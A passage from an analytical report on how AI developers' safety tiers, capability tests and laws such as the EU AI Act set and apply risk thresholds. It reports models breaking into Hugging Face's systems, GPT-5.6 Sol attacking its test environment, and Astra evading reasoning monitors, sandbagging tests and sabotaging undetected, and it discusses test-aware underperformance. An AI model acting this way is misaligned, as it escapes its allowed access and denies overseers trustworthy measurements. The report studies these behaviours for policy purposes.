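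Anthropic considered keeping the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose of the levels. That reasoning is probably right, and an ASL-4 tier with weak requirements would have been a worse basis for a law than no ASL-4 at all.

Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, all involving models past the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. It promises no delay in the more likely case, where several companies are closely matched and some are careless.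 In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses.

Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic committed to regular Risk Reports and to a public roadmap of safety goals, and it grades itself against those goals. In April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Critics focused on the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* describes Anthropic as having walked back a pledge, and judges that the norm of pausing is "fragile and the referee is absent". The disagreement is about whether one company's pause makes the world safer. If rivals would carry on, Anthropic's argument has force. But a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic also acknowledged in the new policy that this situation "has not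 yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before finding out whether rivals would follow.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions

OpenAI's first framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Version 2, released in April 2025, kept only High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for safeguards and clearer guidance on testing and governance.

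In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that the lower levels may have had no practical effect, because every model was at least Low and everyone agreed that OpenAI could release a Medium one. But Mowshowitz valued them as a scale for discussing how close a model was to danger. A law that attached duties only to High and Critical would have lost little when OpenAI removed the lower levels, though a regulator might have liked the earlier warning.

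OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. Under version 1, a model was rated Critical if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its new criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz disagreed. He asked o3, an OpenAI model, about the argument and got the answer "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". He accepted that society would have to deal with much of the problem, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

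OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, so the company can drop a category from its own tiers and still have to address it where a law requires that. The framework also defines loss of control partly by reference to crimes, including a model acting autonomously in a way that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

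On August 18, 2026, OpenAI promised a further rewrite, saying it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to a July incident in which models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life, but the company had not published a new Preparedness Framework by early December.

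*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the group applying the tiers, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. The first version, in May 2024, set critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025 the company attached recommended security levels to its thresholds and began to address models that deceive their developers. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. It added the tracked levels in April 2026.

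The table sorts the main changes by their effect. Some of the labels are debatable.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Loosened |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | New threshold for AI research | Tightened |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Affirmative case replaces preset tests | Tightened the burden of proof, loosened the method |
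| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for help to state weapons programs | Tightened |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Low and Medium levels removed | Little effect on safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion removed | Loosened |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Loosened |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation added | Tightened |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Unconditional commitment replaced by plans and recommendations | Loosened |
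| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular Risk Reports | Tightened disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | "Doubling" means the overall pace of progress | Clarified, with the narrower reading |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Tracked levels added | Tightened |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | New-weapons threshold reworded | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | A steady overall pace doesn't count as acceleration | Clarified, with the narrower reading |

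The companies loosened their tiers about as often as they tightened them, but no single tightening in the table is comparable in scope to Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which changed what the company must do about every future threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It hadn't concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. But version 2.2 of its policy required it to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold or else "act as though the model has surpassed" it. It also had to check that the model didn't need the next standard up.

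Anthropic therefore had to make the model robust against persistent attempts at misuse, which it did largely with classifiers. It also had to protect the weights against non-state attackers. The company had made this security standard easier to meet in its May 14 revision on insiders, eight days before the release.

It remained unclear whether models had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model may answer exam questions well and still be little help with practical lab problems, such as cell cultures that keep dying.

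Anthropic therefore supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trigger depended on this kind of evidence, the developer would usually have replaced the model before learning whether it had met the trigger.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research, February 2026

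On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The company added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Under version 2.2, the company could rule a model out by showing that it couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that could do them had to be tested against the full threshold, which was based on an entry-level researcher's job. That job also includes noticing that a result looks wrong and remembering a month later why an experiment failed. Deciding whether a model could do all of that requires judgment, so some subjectivity is expected. In this case, the people who made the decision worked for the company.

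If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to apply ASL-3 security and write an affirmative case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report with its determination that the model had not crossed the threshold, so it did much of the work that crossing would have required.

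Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4, which concerned doing a junior researcher's job, with a much higher threshold, which concerned doubling the pace of AI progress.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's decision about Astra took less than a month and is the only one of these three to end in a definite finding that a model had crossed a threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been no higher than High.

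Without waiting to be sure, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, which required isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

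The framework requires OpenAI to halt all work on a Critical model until it has specified safeguards, but the company didn't halt all work on Astra. One could argue in its defense that it hadn't yet found the model to be Critical, or that it published a list of controls on the day it announced its concern. A regulator might have accepted either argument or neither, since the framework's wording doesn't settle the question.

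The Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part, also caused some of the slowdown. After it, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. On August 18, many other tasks involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems. The incident and the test results overlapped, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI would have paused because of the tier alone.

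OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varied widely between tasks. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to stop the activity if they can't.

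On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The main evidence came from the expert-led tests described earlier. In one, Astra prepared a file that only had to be opened in a hardened browser to give the model control of the computer. In another, it started with an ordinary account on a hardened operating system and gained full control. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark meant to test it on known ones. OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers.

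OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It had simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident, and good behavior in a familiar scenario may not carry over to a new one.

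OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but initially limited its strongest hacking abilities to a handful of partners, according to Fortune (2026). It planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its program for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

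OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in those safeguards. Its monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which Astra could control better than its predecessor. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. This didn't affect the Critical finding, because a model can't fake a working attack. But because tests determine a model's tier, it would make a future finding that a model is *below* a threshold less convincing.

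Anthropic told reporters that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might make a similar pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were slowing some releases, but neither was stopping, according to the same article.

### Did thresholds move as models approached them?

Companies have a motive to move a threshold when a model is about to cross it. Two recorded changes, both by Anthropic, had suspicious timing. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first had to meet that standard, and it abolished the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it.

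The first of these changed the safeguards but not the threshold. The second spared Anthropic little work in the short run, because the company had already written the sabotage report and had been using ASL-3 safeguards since 2025, but it would spare the company more later. The old policy would have required security against attackers working for states once a model dramatically accelerated AI progress. Under the new policy, Anthropic recommends roughly that level of security for the whole industry, and for itself plans ambitious research into how to achieve it.

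Companies also have an innocent reason to change a threshold as models approach it, because its exact meaning only starts to matter then. For example, nobody had to decide whether doubling progress meant doubling productivity until models began to do serious research. Timing alone can't show whether a company is fixing a badly worded threshold or escaping an inconvenient one. The direction of the change is better evidence, and the net effect in February 2026 was to raise the threshold for automated research.

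Astra is the main evidence on the other side. OpenAI applied the Critical threshold it had published in April 2025, although this delayed an important product. An early critic of that version had been moderately worried about its thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). Cybersecurity was later the first domain in which OpenAI found a model to be Critical.

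The difficulty of complying may explain the difference. Anthropic kept its threshold for known weapons almost unchanged after it could no longer show that its models fell below that threshold, and it describes ASL-3 as having a reasonable cost. OpenAI could absorb several weeks of delay and the extra computing. Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment where the safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. If this pattern holds, voluntary tiers stay fairly stable until compliance becomes too burdensome. A handful of cases can't establish that, but one would expect it of companies that set their own rules.

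### What "cannot rule out" does to a yes-or-no trigger

A legal duty normally either applies or doesn't, but developers' tests can show that a model is below a threshold, show that it is above, or fail to show either. The tests were inconclusive for Opus 4 and, for most of August, for Astra. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported an earlier case, in which OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. The company first treated a released model as High for cybersecurity two months later.

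A duty tied to a threshold could apply only once somebody has shown with 95% confidence that a model is past the threshold, or it could apply unless the company has shown with 95% confidence that the model is below it. If the company's experts put the chance that the model is past the threshold at 40%, the duty applies under the second rule but not the first. The two rules give the same result only when that chance is below 5% or above 95%, so for every model in between, the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

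The burden of proof also affects how thoroughly a developer wants to test, which is a strong argument for "cannot rule out" as a standard. Under that standard, the duty applies unless the developer can rule the danger out, so it has a reason to avoid weak tests that leave doubt. A developer gains from weak tests that find nothing if a regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous.

The rule's weakness is that nobody has said how much doubt is too much. Anthropic applied it to both Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. It decided that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached a threshold, but that it could, with difficulty, rule one out for Opus 4.6. Both decisions may have been right, but version 2.2 sets no level of confidence that an outsider could use to check them. A company that wanted to avoid a duty could accept slightly weaker evidence that its model was below the threshold, without changing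 the threshold or the tests.

The standard may also stop distinguishing between models. Once most frontier models pass the quick biology tests and the slow ones still give ambiguous results, no developer can rule out the danger, so a duty meant for the most dangerous models applies to nearly all frontier models. That might be acceptable if the duty is to adopt inexpensive safeguards, but it would be harder to defend if the duty is to halt development.

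Acting on doubt also has a political drawback. Anthropic could impose safeguards on itself because it was unsure, but it found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for asking the rest of the industry to act.

The timing of a duty depends on the standard too. OpenAI imposed its main restrictions on August 7, when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and made the formal finding 25 days later. If the formal finding had triggered the duty, it would have begun two days before the release, after most of the risky development work. A duty triggered by doubt would have begun in time, but a legislature would also have to decide when it ends. Better evidence resolved the doubt about Astra within a month, but Anthropic still had no clear answer nine months later on the biological threshold that led it to protect Opus 4.

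## What happens to a tier when its tests change

A model can move up a tier without anyone retraining it or rewriting the tier. When a tier depends on a test, testers compare the model's score with a cut-off, and that score depends on the tasks, the elicitation and the grading as well as the model. If a law sets the cut-off at 50% but doesn't specify the other three, changing any of them can put the same model in a different tier.

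Grading probably gets the least attention. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a typical hacking task. If the test allows one attempt per task, the model scores about 20%. If it allows five and counts the task as solved when any attempt works, the model scores about 67% (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>), assuming that the tasks are equally hard and the attempts independent. A developer could honestly report either score, but *CT0* (2026), which describes an AI model for cybersecurity, warns against putting the two kinds of score on the same axis.

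Human graders can disagree just as widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes chemistry experts who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and another gave it a 0.

### A hypothetical test with a 50% line

Suppose a law puts a model in the top tier if it solves at least 50% of 200 hacking tasks. Those 200 are a sample of all the tasks that testers could have written. A model that would solve 46% of the full set could still, by chance, solve at least 50% of the sample and be placed in the top tier.

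The standard error, which measures how far a score typically differs from the true rate, is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points. The line is 4 points, or about 1.1 standard errors, above the true rate. On a normal distribution, about 13% of scores fall beyond that, so the model reaches the top tier by chance roughly one time in eight.

Testers then give the same model better tools, such as a debugger and a program that makes it retry failed steps. Its true rate rises to 58%, and it now reaches the line about 99% of the time, even though its weights and the law have not changed.

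A larger test of 800 tasks would halve the standard error and cut the chance of an accidental pass to about 1%. But with the poor tools, it would still measure 46%, only more precisely.

A regulator could also add a safety margin, for instance by applying the duty to any model that scores 45% or more. The table shows how often models with different true rates would trigger the duty.

| True rate | Past the 50% line? | Duty applies from 50% | Duty applies from 45% |
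|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 0.2% | 7% |
| 46% | No | 13% | 61% |
| 52% | Yes | 71% | 98% |
| 58% | Yes | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The margin reduces the chance of a missed alarm from 29% to 2% for the model at 52%, but raises the chance of a false alarm from 13% to 61% for the model at 46%.

Five points still isn't enough to cover the 12 points that better tools added. To cover them, a regulator would have to act from 38%, and would then flag most models with a true rate of 40%, including ones that better tools would barely improve. Choosing a margin also requires knowing how large the gain is likely to be. When Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in 2024, it said it couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques.

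Repeated testing creates another problem. A model that averages 52% scores below 50% in 29% of tests, so a developer that runs three fresh versions of the test has a 64% chance of getting at least one score below 50%. The law would have to state how many attempts a developer gets and which of them count.

### How much elicitation changes a score

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about one test setup. It cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks, results differed more between elicitation methods than between versions of the model.

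*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a gain far larger than the hypothetical 12 points. The researchers had other AI models build scaffolds for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. A scaffold is software that organizes a model's work, for example by splitting a problem into steps and checking the answers. The small model scored 0.489 out of 1 without a scaffold. Across 72 runs, scaffolds added 0.275 on average, and the best one raised the score to 0.912. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same weights would have fallen just below the threshold without a scaffold and far above it with the best one.

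The tasks there involved reasoning about other people's beliefs, so the gains may not carry over to weapons or hacking. The scaffolds also helped stronger models less, because those models made fewer errors that a scaffold could correct. Safety tiers mostly concern the strongest models, so the gains for those models may be smaller too.

Spending more on computation doesn't always raise an AI model's score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) rescored finished runs of AI agents as if the money had run out earlier. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with spending, but by amounts that varied widely between models. On a defensive task, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a substantially larger budget. Success grew much more slowly after about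 150,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The choice of benchmark mattered more than any other factor in that study.

So a statute couldn't rely on one fixed budget to show every model's full capability. It could require a developer to disclose the budget it used and show that the score had stopped rising, which would at least reveal a test that ended too early.

A model's safeguards can also affect its test results. For several biology tests on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. A regulator who tested the public version would have measured the safeguards along with the capability.

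How much elicitation is appropriate depends on which attackers the tier is meant to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to match the resources of the attackers it worries about, including fine-tuning and teams of cooperating models. The paper scored this promise at 75%, partly because the company didn't specify what resources it assumed attackers would have.

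Attackers' resources also grow after the test. A model that was below the threshold in January may be above it in June because somebody has published a better scaffold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. This seems a good fit for tiers. For example, a tier determination could be based on the assumption that no public tool raises the model's score by more than five points, and the model would be reassessed if one did.

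### An easier test or a hidden ability

A model may score higher on a new test only because the test is easier, in which case the cut-off should rise too. If a replacement set of tasks raises the score of every model near the cut-off by 12 points, a 50% cut-off on the old set corresponds to about 62% on the new one. A law that kept the cut-off at 50% would unintentionally become stricter.

But the new test may have revealed an ability that the old one missed. In that case, the line should stay at 50% and the model should move up a tier, because moving the line would hide what the testers found. A developer facing expensive duties has a reason to say that the test got easier, and a regulator who wants more control has a reason to say that it revealed a missed ability.

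Several kinds of evidence can help to settle it:

- **Scores on both versions.** Testers can give both versions to the same models and to human experts. Easier tasks should raise nearly everyone's score, including the experts'. Better tools for the model should leave the experts' scores alone.
- **Records of the old failures.** If the model failed because a tool crashed, time ran out or it refused to answer, the old test was probably missing an ability. If it tried a sensible range of approaches and none worked, the new tasks may be easier.
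- **Work outside the test.** A model that breaks into current, well-defended software has the ability, however hard the benchmark was.

A scaffold can make even this evidence ambiguous, because the scaffold may do part of the reasoning. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the models that built the scaffolds worked out the structure of the problem once, and the small model followed it. Whether the small model then has the ability is debatable, but if attackers can get the scaffold too, the answer hardly matters for a tier meant to stop them.

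Anthropic rebuilt a virology test so that newer models could use their settings for longer reasoning, and it published scores from both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. Neither model had changed, but a cut-off of 0.57 would have covered only Opus 5 under the old test and only Mythos 5 under the new one.

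Moving the threshold couldn't have fixed this, because one score went down and the other went up. Anthropic considers the differences too small to be meaningful, which is plausible. All four scores were also far above its benchmark for notable performance, the human experts' average of 0.221. But the choice of version would matter a lot for a model close to a legal threshold.

A lower score is just as hard to interpret. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on the version rebuilt without historical flaws. Astra may have memorized some of the old flaws from its training data, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Testers could check by giving both versions to an older model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. If its score also fell, that would show the new tasks are harder. If the top tier had required 50% on this benchmark,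 Astra would have dropped out of it when OpenAI replaced the tasks, even though experts had watched it break into hardened software.

Developers can make changes to their tests easier to follow by reporting old and new measures together. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests for Astra in September and added the model's results on the new versions to the system card. Anthropic began using more sensitive measures for a task in which models design RNA sequences, but kept its benchmarks on the original measures so that it could still compare new models with earlier ones and with people.

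### When every new model passes

Developers designed many of their quick tests to rule out a danger. A model that can't answer questions about virology, for example, is unlikely to help anyone much with a virus. Researchers call a test like this saturated once every new model passes it, and it is then no longer useful.

A hypothetical example shows how much information a test can lose. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass the test. A model that fails has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has about a 70% chance. A few years later, harmless models have improved at exam questions, and 90% of them pass too. A model that passes now has a 21% chance of being dangerous, barely more than the 20% chance before testing. A failure would still be reassuring, but few models fail.

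Anthropic's tests for known biological weapons have more or less reached this point. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the mark was 0.80. On the rebuilt virology test it scored 0.58, compared with 0.221 for experts. Anthropic concluded only that the model may have crossed the threshold.

The same system card describes tests that Anthropic has stopped using or plans to drop. Anthropic didn't run its automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of the pace of progress, many of which it keeps confidential. This evidence may match the threshold's wording more closely, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

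Anthropic also plans to retire a test in which models design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, well short of even the threshold for low concern. But Anthropic doubts that the scores predict whether a design would work in a laboratory, since the automatic grader may reject valid approaches and accept designs that wouldn't produce a functioning virus. Under a statute that named this test, the low score would have counted in the model's favor even though the developer had lost confidence in the test.

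Saturation can also give a developer a reason to set aside a high score. On a test in which models run a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored in Anthropic's Tier 2 range for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still used the test to rank that model between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

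Anthropic's doubts about the simulated targets are reasonable, because fooling a simulated person may be easier than fooling a real one. But if the score had been the legal trigger, Mythos 5.1 would have been in Tier 2. A law that lets developers set aside saturated tests would also need to set a deadline for replacing them. Otherwise, a model could be left out of a tier because it scored too high on that tier's test.

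### Models that recognize tests

A model's score can also fall because it recognizes a test and deliberately fails some tasks. In the hypothetical example, a model with a true rate of 58% that fails a fifth of the tasks it could solve scores about 46%, the same as the model with poor tools. The regulator sees a score below the line in both cases.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognize tests. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google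 scored highest in its family.

Measured test awareness also depends on elicitation. A fixed set of questions that worked well for one model understated another's ability by up to 0.08, more than the gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in the study. Results also depended on which model had written the real conversations, because all the judges rated Claude's the most natural.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that different benchmarks measure different aspects of evaluation awareness. A law that required testing for evaluation awareness would therefore have to specify which aspect to test.

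Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognize a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and act on it. Anthropic's monitoring found no cases of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Models can also use their knowledge of a test to cheat, so some high scores need checking as well as low ones.

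### Trials with people

The biological tiers mostly concern how much a model helps people, so the most direct evidence comes from uplift trials like the experiment described earlier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that these trials are increasingly cited in decisions about releasing models, and warns that the results of misuse studies depend on who takes part and what resources they have.

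*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little lab experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

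Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial can't show that the models didn't help either. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%. People with AI got further in most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

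*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result with models from about the same period. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and did design and coding tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet and outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results.

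The two trials suggest that AI helped novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. If a tier required only that a model "significantly helps novices with biology", the models of mid-2025 would probably meet it in the computer trial but not in the laboratory trial. A legislature would have to choose which kind of task counted. Laboratory work is closer to making a weapon but takes longer to test.

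In the computer trial, AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices weren't getting the models' best performance, so people's skill with AI is part of the elicitation. As people get more practice, a repeat of the trial could show more uplift from the same models.

Some of this ambiguity disappears if researchers set the criteria in advance. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues did this for Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They specified the minimum and maximum training participants could have, which stages of an attack a plan had to cover, and that the attack had to aim for at least 100 casualties. Some participants planned with a model from the start, others planned without one, and a third group revised their own unaided plans with a model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing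 which group had written them.

The study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. Another of its criteria was whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD, and by that criterion the model produced expert-level output in all four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. So even with careful definitions, the model's tier for biology would depend on whether the law used the quality of the instructions or the improvement in the plans.

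The comparison group matters as much as the criterion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that Reflection, an AI developer, ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using only Beam or only Kimi K3, a rival model. Because the sample was small and had a significant outlier, Reflection said it could conclude only that neither model gave novices material help. But a comparison between two models can't establish this by itself, because both could help equally. It is better suited to showing whether Beam adds to the danger that Kimi K3 already poses, which is a different legal question.

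Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace a rare specialist. In an exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, although the specialists scored slightly higher. It looks as if the model replaced a specialist, but the exercise covered only five teams and a defensive problem.

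Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, that decision rested mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts found the model's judgment, ideas and technical guidance lacking. Participants generally used an earlier version that lacked the usual refusals, and Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the final model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, so its decision may well be right, but relying on the earlier version weakened the evidence for it.

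## What current and proposed AI laws use as thresholds

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the most powerful general-purpose models. To decide which models are covered, all four start from the amount of computation used in training, and the three states add a minimum for the developer's revenue. None of the four uses a developer's tier for this purpose. Developers' tiers still have legal effect in the three states, which require large developers above those minimums to describe their own capability thresholds and can fine them for not following what they wrote.

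### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties in this area for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers, as the Act calls developers, must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to enter the class. The model can have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, or the Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

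If a provider trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of computation, the law presumes the first of these findings, that the model has high-impact capabilities. This presumption is rebuttable, which means it holds unless the provider disproves it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan training well ahead and allocate the computing power up front, according to the explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, so the provider will often know before training begins that its model will meet the condition.

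With the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. Under Commission guidelines, the argument should rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the provider doesn't support the argument well enough, the Commission rejects it and the model stays in the class. The burden of proof is therefore on the provider, and one with evidence as ambiguous as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 would not get the exception.

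However, the provider may have an easier task than ruling out a dangerous capability. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, describes the task as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Public benchmarks routinely compare models, whereas a trial of whether a model helps people make weapons can take months and be inconclusive. But a comparison with other models measures only rank, so a model could fall behind the leaders, and perhaps out of the class, without becoming any less dangerous.

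The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives reach, scalability and scaffolding as reasons why a model behind the state of the art might still pose such a risk. An annex to the Act lists criteria for designation, including benchmark results, the size or quality of the training data and the number of users. After six months, a provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

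The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a binding rule it adopts under powers in the statute, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. In July 2026 the threshold in the text was still the original 10<sup>25</sup>.

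### The state laws

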